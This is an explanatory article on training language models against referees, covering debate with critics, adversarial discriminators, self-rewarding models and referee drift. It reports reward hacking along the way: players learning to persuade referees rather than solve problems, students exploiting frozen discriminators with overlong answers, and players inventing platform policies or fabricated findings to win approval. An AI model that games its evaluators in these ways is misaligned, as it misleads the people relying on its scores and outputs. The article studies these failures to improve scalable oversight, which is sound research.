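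In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the author to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction both with and without a critic, and peak accuracy recovered to nearly its usual level. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way for the author to win. This test is fairly mild, because a prompted instruction is probably easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

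### Variants that failed

Because debate is resource-intensive and hard to balance, Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler changes to solo judging. In one, the referee saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. Players exploited these pairwise verdicts faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the referee often chose on grounds other than correctness. Even with a correct solution for comparison, the referee still had to find the errors in a wrong one itself, because neither solution criticized the other.

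Another variant made the author write numbered steps of limited length, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than under ordinary solo judging. The format may have taken effort away from the mathematics.

Allowing draws in the debate also did no better than solo judging, and neither did using a critic that was frozen while the author trained. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the two together is essential, but these runs were preliminary.

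### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 by using best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500. A weaker open-weight referee then estimated the probability that each solution was right, given the arguments. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques stands in for training the critic, as choosing the solution that best survives criticism does for the author.

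The main tests used 28 problems from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the referee's verdict alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an unselected critique reversed the decline in accuracy. Using the harshest of ten critiques instead made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of problem. On programming and puzzles, critiques helped more than giving the author more room to think, but on proofs the extra thinking helped more.

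On one programming problem from these tests, a critique containing an arithmetic error led the referee to correctly reject a solution. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree, and the solution used a guessed formula. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6, and the referee gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another arrived at 4 and called the formula refuted, and the referee's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and, on average, four more to reach the second.

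A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post reports that averaging the referee's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the harshest one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Several critiques that take little compute may therefore be more useful than one strong critic, at least at first.

These results conflict with Google DeepMind's less than they seem to. Choosing the best of 20 solutions applies much less optimization pressure than a long training run, and an ordinary critic may be enough until the author learns to get past it. Choosing this way also treats each problem separately, so it can't build up a trick that works on all of them, as training can. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the referee carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them does. Arcadia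 Alignment regards the value of a trained critic as an open question.

### Which referees can use a critic

A critique helps only if the referee can learn something from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by pairing stronger models with weaker referees, without training any of them. In each pairing, the stronger model played both author and critic. The critic could agree with the author, so this was closer to an independent second opinion than to a contest. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the author picks an answer and defends it without a critic.

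*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an expanded post by Elasky and colleagues, adds mathematics to the original programming and logic tasks. The table shows how much debate changed balanced accuracy, the average of the referee's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. A gain of 14 points in balanced accuracy equals a gain of 0.28 in discrimination.

| Author and critic | Referee | Task | Change in points |
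|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | mathematics | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | mathematics | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | mathematics | +2.3 (not significant) |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | programming | +1.1 (not significant) |
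| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.7 (not significant) |

In the original five pairings, which exclude mathematics, two conditions separated the three successes from the two failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided referee at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the referee had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, the referee accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The gpt-oss referee met neither condition. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it visibly checked the solution 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

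Two programming examples make the second condition clearer. In one, Elasky and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The program didn't account for the fact that the sum can't be less than 2n − 1 for a tree with n points. Without the critic, the referee tried a few easy inputs and accepted the program. After the critic named the bound and a failing input, the referee checked both and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, but the gpt-oss referee wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for this and accepted the program.

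Visible checking still does not guarantee independent judgement. The referees did much worse when the critic was wrong, which suggests that they often just followed the critic. Part of this drop may be because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. With gpt-oss on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues report a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers (macro-F1) of 0.746 for debate and 0.682 for open consultancy, in which the author defends its answer unopposed. But the score was 0.750 when the referee saw only the author's answer, with no further argument. The author's one-sided defence had misled the referee, and adding a critic only undid that effect. Solo judging is therefore the right baseline for designers who would otherwise use it.

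Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the original successful pairings, verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time, so one critique was enough. Players that haven't been trained for debate may be unable to use a second turn effectively.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the problems differed in difficulty. Google DeepMind's player still had much room to improve, both at solving its problems and at criticising solutions. In the concurrent experiment with the harsh critic, the player could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. A critic with few real errors to find also has a stronger incentive to invent them.

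Whoever speaks last has an advantage. A critic who speaks last can tailor its attack to the solution, while the author has to prepare for every possible attack, so the referee is more likely to reject good work. If the author speaks last, the referee is more likely to accept bad work. On the formal proofs, rebuttals raised the author's approval rate but lowered accuracy. With Google DeepMind's weakened referee, which the critic easily swayed, a rebuttal helped. Designers can therefore measure which error their referee makes more often before deciding who speaks last.

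The experiments also measure success differently. Arnesen et al. and Elasky et al. measured verdicts, while Kenton et al. and Arcadia Alignment focused mainly on the author's answers. Better verdicts should make a better reward, but the author may not be able to learn much from it, and an author can improve even with verdicts that are mostly too harsh. If the referee will later judge real work, or if people will rely on the critiques, a rise in the author's accuracy isn't a sufficient measure of success.

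### Writing and disputes about values

All of these experiments used questions with right answers. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown that debate training produces better essays, stories or advice. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important open question.

The mechanism should carry over best to flaws that a critic can point to. If an essay on charging drivers contains an invented figure, or contradicts itself about whether traffic fell, the critic can quote the passage and the referee can check it. Elasky and colleagues also suggest inconsistency across sections as a target. But a 100-word limit is tighter when criticizing a long essay than a short calculation, and a long essay gives the critic much more to nitpick. A critic can call any essay one-sided, vague or dull, and no calculation will show that the objection is spurious. An author trained against such a critic may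 learn to hedge every claim, because a bland essay is harder to attack.

Disputes about values are harder still. Suppose the author defends the charge because it reduces pollution, and the critic objects that it hurts poorer drivers. Both may be right, so the referee has to decide how much each consideration matters. The debate can inform this choice but can't show that it is correct. If the referee usually favours fairness over efficiency, both players will learn to argue in terms of fairness, and the debate will reinforce that preference instead of correcting it.

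Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of true answers. That would be a useful start, but players trained against reasoning referees have already fooled outside models by inventing platform policies. A safer first test would be to have people compare essays by authors trained with and without a critic, to see whether the critic made the essays better or only harder to attack. Planting factual errors would show whether the critic helps the referee notice them.

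## What generative adversarial networks showed about trained referees

A frozen referee keeps the weaknesses it started with, and the players can find them at any point in training. An obvious remedy is to retrain the referee on the players' latest outputs, which image researchers have been doing for more than a decade. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator corresponds to the player and the discriminator to the referee.

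### A score that tracks a ratio

Let p be the distribution of real samples, π the distribution of the generator's samples, and D(y) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is real. The two models push the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over π, max over D: E[log D(y)] with y drawn from p, plus E[log(1 − D(y))] with y drawn from π.

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving high probabilities to real samples and low ones to generated samples. The generator lowers it by producing samples to which the discriminator gives high probabilities.

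A particular sample y contributes p(y) · log D(y) + π(y) · log(1 − D(y)). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)).

The odds that y is real, D/(1 − D), are therefore p(y)/π(y), so the score depends only on how common y is among real samples compared with generated ones.

Suppose essays on charging drivers open with either an anecdote or a statistic, and people choose the anecdote 80% of the time. The best discriminator's scores depend on what the player does:

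| Player's share of anecdotes | Score for an anecdote | Score for a statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

At first, opening with an anecdote earns a higher reward than opening with a statistic, so the player writes more anecdotes. Once it uses them as often as the human writers do, both openings earn the same reward. If it overshoots to 95% anecdotes, the retrained discriminator rewards statistics more, and the player goes back to using fewer anecdotes. A discriminator frozen at the first row would keep rewarding anecdotes more until every essay opened with one. Neither discriminator measures whether anecdotes make better essays.

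Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator ends up reproducing the real distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator gives every sample a one-half probability of being real. The proof assumes that both models can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every small change in the generator.

Designers have to keep the two models at roughly matched strength. If the generator trains for too long between discriminator updates, it can collapse onto a few outputs that currently score well. If the discriminator becomes too strong, it rejects every generated output with near certainty, and the generator gets little information about how to improve. To strengthen the signal early in training, Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D).

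### Why text was harder than images

Pixel values vary continuously, so one can calculate how a slight change to each pixel of a generated image would change the discriminator's score, and use this gradient to adjust the generator's weights. But no word lies 1% of the way from "toll" to "charge", so a gradient pointing in that direction is of little use. The discriminator also scores only finished texts, so if it rejects a 500-word essay, the score doesn't indicate which words caused the rejection.

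*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) dealt with both difficulties by treating writing as a game like Go, where the result is known only at the end. The reward was the probability the discriminator gave that a text was real, and a policy-gradient method, from the same family as GRPO, made sequences with high rewards more probable. To estimate the value of a single word, SeqGAN completed the unfinished text several times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores. This setup is very close to a self-play loop with a co-evolving referee, except that real texts supply half of the referee's training examples.

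Yu and colleagues first trained SeqGAN's generator by maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of making the words of real texts as probable as possible, and then trained it adversarially. In one test, a small random network served as the true source of the language, so they could measure exactly how improbable each generator's outputs were under it. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and maximum likelihood alone scored 9.04, where lower is better. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 short poems had a human author. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% of the maximum-likelihood model's poems and 60% of the real ones.

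The frequency of discriminator updates also mattered. When the generator trained for many steps between updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

### Better samples or fewer kinds of sample

Neither of SeqGAN's tests measured whether the outputs differed from one another. On the test with the random network, a generator that always wrote the most probable sequence would have beaten every competitor.

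Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by lowering the temperature of an ordinary maximum-likelihood model, the setting that controls how often it chooses a word other than the most probable one. The model scored 9.40 on SeqGAN's test at the normal temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 near zero, where it repeats a single sequence. The best of the four published GANs in the comparison scored 6.91.

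A fair comparison therefore has to cover both quality and diversity. Caccia and colleagues ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The maximum-likelihood models produced better text than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, although the team's own GAN had received six times as many tuning trials. On news text, for example, a maximum-likelihood model at temperature 0.8 beat LeakGAN, a successor of SeqGAN, on both quality and diversity. Its outputs shared more short word sequences with real text (0.32 against 0.27) and fewer with each other (0.41 against 0.51).

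The generator's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training started. Much of the apparent improvement in its writing came from this narrower range of outputs, which a lower sampling temperature can produce without adversarial training. Wang's GSM8K players likewise seemed to improve mostly because they became less random. Experiments that report better texts from a player trained against a referee should probably include the untrained player at a lower temperature as a control.

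The most successful GANs in these comparisons had also stayed close to their maximum-likelihood starting point. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed the maximum-likelihood pretraining. Its discriminator scored the text after every word, which gave the generator something to learn from even when the full sentence was obviously fake. Large batches reduced noise in the updates, and regularisation kept the discriminator from memorising the real texts.

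The resulting model, ScratchGAN, did not collapse in any of 50 runs with different random seeds. To measure quality and diversity together, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues compared the distributions of real and generated sentences in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between the distributions was 0.015 for ScratchGAN and 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pre-training. By this measure, ScratchGAN was also slightly better than maximum likelihood.

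ScratchGAN had a much worse perplexity than the maximum-likelihood model, 154 compared with 42. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step of a real text. The comparison favours the maximum-likelihood model, which was trained on this objective, but such a large gap suggests that ScratchGAN gave little probability to much of what people write. By 2019, researchers could keep a trained referee stable, but for writing it had no clear advantage over imitating the reference texts directly.

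### The return of the discriminator

The idea came back once the generator and the discriminator could both start from capable language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it for distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The paper calls its method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which had answered about 200,000 prompts, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator started as a copy of the student and learned, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to score the teacher's response above the student's. GRPO then trained the student on the discriminator's scores for eight student responses to each prompt.

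Chi and colleagues tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They trained a student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens on the test prompts. They report thousands of stable steps with no sign of exploitation when the discriminator kept training.

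The table of anecdotes and statistics suggests why. If the teacher's responses were slightly longer than the early student's, a frozen discriminator could have learned to reward length and kept rewarding it well after the student's responses had become longer than the teacher's. An updated discriminator would learn that very long responses now came only from the student.

The distilled students also did better in evaluations. GPT-4o scored responses against its own reference answers, with a score of 50 meaning the two were equally good. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses reached 50.6. Human annotators preferred the GAD students in more than half of the comparisons and the alternatives in fewer than 30%, with few exceptions.

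These scores need some caution because Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o scores both to measure the gain and to choose the checkpoint, taking the highest-scoring one with an acceptable response length. The length limit also suggests that updating the discriminator had not fully solved the length problem. The three Qwen students averaged 414 to 439 tokens on the main test set, about a third more than the teacher, and a perfect discriminator would have penalised that difference. Ordinary fine-tuning came within about ten tokens of the teacher's length.

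Balance between the student and the discriminator was as important as in the earlier GANs. When the discriminator had no initial training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning (49.2) and well below the full method (50.8). Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Telling teacher from student is not ranking the student's work

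A discriminator can reliably distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's and still be a poor referee. GRPO needs scores that identify the best of the student's eight responses, but the discriminator learns only to score the teacher's response above all of them.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the training loss is even lower when differences between the student's responses are ignored. For any given average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses receive the same score. Suppose the teacher's response scores 3 and two student responses score 0 and 2. The average Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.18. If both student responses score 1 instead, the average score is unchanged but the loss falls to about 0.13.

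In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of the response groups had nearly flat scores, with a spread below 15% of the overall spread. This share was about the same early, midway and late in training. GRPO amplifies the small and possibly meaningless differences within these groups.

Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve. The share of flat groups then stayed below 2%, and each flat group consisted of eight identical responses. They also report better-performing students. However, the term only requires the scores to differ. Whether the best response gets the highest score still depends on what the discriminator has learned from comparing student and teacher responses.

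### Keeping old outputs in the discriminator's training

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose a student often invents facts, learns to refuse instead, and then starts inventing facts again. While the student was refusing, the discriminator was trained on no invented facts, so it may no longer recognise them.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier response by the student. Once the pool is full, half of each discriminator batch comes from it. The student still trains only on new responses, so the old ones affect it only through the discriminator's scores.

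They illustrate the effect with the proportions used above for anecdotes and statistics. The teacher produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. For a discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, the best score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the probability among the negative examples, plus a constant. The difference in reward between A and B is

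log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77.

Now suppose earlier students produced A and B equally often. A half-and-half mixture of old and new responses contains 35% A and 65% B, so the difference becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

The discriminator still prefers A, but a temporary swing in the student's behaviour now has less effect on the reward.

By the same arithmetic, old responses can bias the reward. If the student now gives A 80% of the time, as the teacher does, a discriminator trained only on new responses would score A and B equally. With the old responses mixed in, 65% of the negatives are A, and the discriminator still scores A about 0.77 higher than B. The student would therefore give A more than 80% of the time until the pool reflected its newer responses. Ma and colleagues show that old examples make the reward more accurate only if they reduce its noise by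 more than the bias they add.

In their experiments, the trade was worthwhile. They distilled GPT-5-Chat into a Qwen and a Llama student, training each with three random seeds, and had three models judge the results on four sets of prompts. Keeping old responses raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge. GAD itself had gained 0.6 to 4.1 points over the undistilled students. The new method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though Ma and colleagues warn that these comparisons share prompts and are not independent.

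The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator did worse than chance six times, scoring the student's responses above the teacher's more often than not. With old responses in the mixture, this happened once.

In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried training ScratchGAN against past versions of its generator and discriminator, but found no benefit. ScratchGAN was already stable, however, so there may have been little instability for old examples to reduce.

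Other methods stabilise training by slowing the discriminator's learning. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to play chords along with a musician, adapts the timing of discriminator updates because a constantly changing reward destabilises training. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, skip most updates while the discriminator is classifying too accurately. Skipping these updates may explain why larger discriminators helped in their experiments but not in GAD.

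### Resemblance to a reference text

Evidence from writing tasks suggests that an updated discriminator discourages collapse. Bou and colleagues asked a model for a credible research abstract without naming a field, though all the reference abstracts were biomedical. One referee was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the field and a real abstract to compare with each generated one. Its rewards rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they remained about as varied as at the start. The two referees were different models and gave different forms of verdict, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

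*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with stories. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained against a frozen Gemini model that compared its stories with human ones, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. The researchers then multiplied the frozen referee's verdict by the score of a discriminator trained on human stories. Training on this combined score raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as judge. Training with the frozen referee alone led to a slightly higher win rate, but the stories were less varied and less like human ones.

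The discriminator could not replace the referee, though. By itself, it kept the stories close to human ones but hardly raised the win rate. In a separate experiment on fixing faulty programs, training with it led the model to make small edits, as a human programmer would, but did not make the programs correct more often. The size of an edit was easy to see in the examples, but correctness was only implicit in them.

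A discriminator may also judge resemblance by the wrong features. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. Summaries of plot, style and tone worked better, but the designers had to decide which features should count.

Rewarding a model for resembling reference examples did produce correct answers in another of Bou and colleagues' experiments. A model trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a discriminator as its only source of reward, reached 94.9% accuracy. This was about the same as with an exact check of the answers (93.8%), though after longer training. But each multiplication has only one right answer, so resembling the correct reference examples means being right, and the discriminator can distinguish them from the model's mistakes only by detecting errors. Good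 essays on charging drivers, by contrast, can differ in almost every sentence, and a bad essay can share most of their features.

Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. Scientists who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. The rate was 44% before training and 37% for the best frontier model tested. The later abstracts had more coherent arguments, and some included preliminary findings to justify their hypotheses. The model had no findings to report, so it must have made them up. Real abstracts often mention such findings, and the discriminator had no way to check whether they existed.

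Even a perfect discriminator would penalize a player for surpassing the reference examples. If a player wrote an essay better than anything in the reference set, p(y) would be close to zero, and so would the score. This matters less in distillation, where the goal is to match the teacher, than in self-play, which is meant to make players better than any available example.

In all these systems, the discriminator has to keep recognising the same reference texts, whether human stories, grant abstracts or GPT-5-Chat's responses, however much the generator changes. A self-play referee may have no such texts, particularly when the players argue about new questions or work beyond the level of existing examples. Designers can still retrain the referee on the players' outputs, but they then need another source of labels to stop its standards from drifting as the players change.

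## Freezing the referee or training it with the players

A frozen referee applies the same standard in every round. If it gives an essay 6 out of 10 in the first round, it will give the same essay a 6 in the tenth, so a rising average at least means the players' essays have changed. But the players can learn to exploit the referee's flaws, or improve beyond what it can judge.

A co-evolving referee, which designers update between or during rounds, can learn to reject a new trick or to separate essays that used to receive the same score. Its standards may also change so that equal work gets a different score than before, which is called referee drift. Some changes are corrections, as when an old essay's score falls because the referee has learned to notice an invented traffic figure in it. Scores alone don't show whether the referee has made such a correction or has adapted to whatever the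 players now write.

Freezing the referee has worked better in some experiments, and updating it has worked better in others. Much of the difference seems to come from where the updated referee gets its labels.

### Models that grade their own answers

An early way to let the referee improve was to use one model as both player and referee. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. It then trained with DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. It received no further grading examples, so its grading changed only because the player and referee shared weights.

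After two such rounds, the model's agreement with human rankings had risen from 78.7% to 81.7%. Training on the 1,630 grading examples had made a larger difference, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also grew from an average of 1,092 characters to 2,552, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and also found the later versions better.

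The ranking test used answers written by people, so it didn't measure how well the model judged its own increasingly long answers. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judging skill directly. The model also acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own verdicts, and it learns from both the answers and the verdicts it prefers. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way brought its verdicts closer to those of people and GPT-4, but required a new form of length control to keep its answers from getting longer.

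A model that grades its own verdicts gets no outside information about which are right. Suppose readers don't care whether an essay has a tidy ending, but the referee picks the tidy one 60% of the time when two essays are otherwise equal. If designers use single verdicts as training labels, 60% of the labels favour tidy endings. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the referee keeps predicting 60%, so training doesn't change its preference. If designers average many verdicts on each pair and label the overall favourite as the winner, every label favours the tidy ending, and training pushes the preference towards 100%. Self-training may still help because averaging can remove random errors, but averaging also amplifies any bias the verdicts share.

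The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the referee with the player but warns that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable referee without human preference data. The two can also settle into reward hacking that is harder to notice.

### A world with 4,096 possible texts

Nobody can list every possible essay and its true quality, so drift in language models is hard to measure exactly. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a world small enough to measure it exactly. A "text" is four symbols, each from a set of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible texts. Each text has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the referee. The player and the referee are small neural networks, and at the start the referee's scores partly agree with true quality.

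In the basic loop, the referee updates on the player's texts after every player update, with no outside labels. The true quality of the texts jumped in the first iteration and then hardly changed, while the referee's scores for them rose throughout. By the third iteration, the player was producing almost the same text every time. The referee was therefore learning from less and less varied texts, and its ranking of the full set of texts got worse.

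Sarr compared this loop with six alternatives. The table gives the player's average true quality at the end and the rank correlation between the referee's scores and true quality.

| Arrangement | True quality | Referee's agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Referee updates after every player update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen referee | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| One referee update per ten player updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
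| One update per ten, plus corrections from some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average score of several referees | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Referee periodically reset towards its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Referee continuously corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the referee kept it from drifting but hardly improved the player's texts. Slower updates led to better texts, although the referee agreed slightly less with true quality overall than the frozen one did. Agreement across all 4,096 texts therefore isn't enough to predict how much the player's texts will improve. The referee's ability to rank the few texts the player is likely to try next probably matters more.

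The corrections used true labels for a small random sample of texts and helped mainly when the referee also updated slowly. For essays, such labels would have to come from people or another anchor.

Averaging three or five referees rescued one run that had got stuck on poor texts, but it didn't improve on the better runs. Resetting the referee every three or five iterations helped some runs find better texts and destabilised others.

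The gain from slower updates may be smaller than it looks. Sarr tried several settings of each remedy and reported the best, which makes the remedies look better relative to the basic loop. The stuck run also lowered the basic loop's average. Averaging referees raised mean quality by 0.15, mostly by improving that run, so about half of the 0.32 gain from slower updates could also come from improving it.

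This world shows that drift and collapse require neither language nor a large model. It also lets Sarr rule out that the player plateaued because it had already found the best texts, since the player with the fully corrected referee went on to reach 2.214. But it can't show that ten is a good ratio for essays, because this player runs out of new things to try within a few iterations, while a language model can keep finding new ways to write an essay for much longer. A pretrained referee also has general knowledge that may slow its drift or give it different biases.

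### Wrong verdicts with a frozen and an updated referee

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for language models in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts to answer prompts safely, and treated GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. After three rounds, agreement had risen to 91.1%, and the share of answers that GPT-5 approved had risen from 89.9% to 92.2%.

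Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the model's correct verdicts. When this lowered the initial agreement to 80.6%, the gain in approved answers shrank to 0.3 percentage points. At 72.1% agreement, the share of approved answers fell by 13.3 points.

They repeated the experiment with a frozen referee to see how much of this damage came from updating it. Both versions shared the first update, in which the wrong labels lowered the share of approved answers by about half a point. Over the next two rounds, the share fell another 12.8 points with the updated referee and 0.1 with the frozen one. When initial agreement was only 17.0%, the further drops were 48.8 points with the updated referee and 6.0 with the frozen one.

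Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights. If an update that improves the answers also improves the verdicts, each gain supports the next. Wrong labels can make an update worsen the verdicts, which produces more wrong labels. The researchers prove that a single update can do this damage under certain conditions, but not that the damage must lead to collapse over many rounds.

The point at which training becomes harmful varies by model and task. Llama-3.2-3B got worse even without reversed verdicts, and its share of approved answers dropped from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because most answers were safe. A referee that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time at the start, more than the real referee did.

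The referee can also be partly frozen. Before each round, Zhu and colleagues calculated which weight changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and halved that part of every update. With this restraint, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still slightly below where it started. Three stronger models kept nearly all their gains.

### J-Zero's labels

Freezing limits the damage from bad verdicts, but it also prevents the referee from improving. Another option is to update the referee with labels that don't depend on its own verdicts. Chu and colleagues tried this in J-Zero, published in August 2026. A task-setter, a solver and a referee train in turn, and each round has three updates:

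1. The task-setter trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores badly.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps on the tasks that produced the widest spread of scores.
3. The referee trains for 8 steps, using the Bradley–Terry loss, on pairs of answers to tasks set aside for this purpose.

The referee starts as an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, from the same series as the referee in Language Self-Play, and stays fixed while the players train.

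The label on each pair of answers depends on how the players produced them. In a role-asymmetry pair, the solver and the task-setter answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. This teaches the referee to recognise answers below the solver's level.

A subtask-amplification pair is meant to give the referee an example of an answer above that level. For a request to plan a family's week in Paris, the task-setter listed five subtasks: transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the plan. The solver answers each subtask, and the task-setter combines the results into one answer. This combined answer is treated as better than the solver's single-attempt answer.

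Chu and colleagues checked these labels by showing the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8 in both orders and leaving out ties. In the first round, Claude preferred the supposedly better answer in 87.9% of role-asymmetry pairs but in only 21.1% of subtask-amplification pairs, because the solver was still too weak to do the subtasks well. As the tasks became harder for both players, the figure for role-asymmetry pairs fell to about 66%. For subtask-amplification pairs, it passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached roughly 70–80%.

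The referee trains on equal numbers of both kinds, so by Claude's judgement only about 55% of its labels were right in the first round, compared with roughly 70% in later ones. The way a pair is made is evidence about which answer is better, but it can be badly misleading, and a designer who relied on it without an audit would not have noticed how many first-round labels were wrong.

The referee might also learn to recognise features of the winning answers that have little to do with quality. For example, combined answers probably cover more points. Results on RM-Bench, a separate set of labelled pairs, are some evidence against this. The referee's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style. It fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on the easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one. If the referee had simply learned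 to prefer elaborate answers, its accuracy would have fallen on the hard pairs and risen on the easy ones.

### What updating the referee added

The main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base for both players. Chu and colleagues averaged the results separately for benchmarks with checkable answers or instructions and for open-ended benchmarks.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
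| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen referee | 52.72 | 16.37 |
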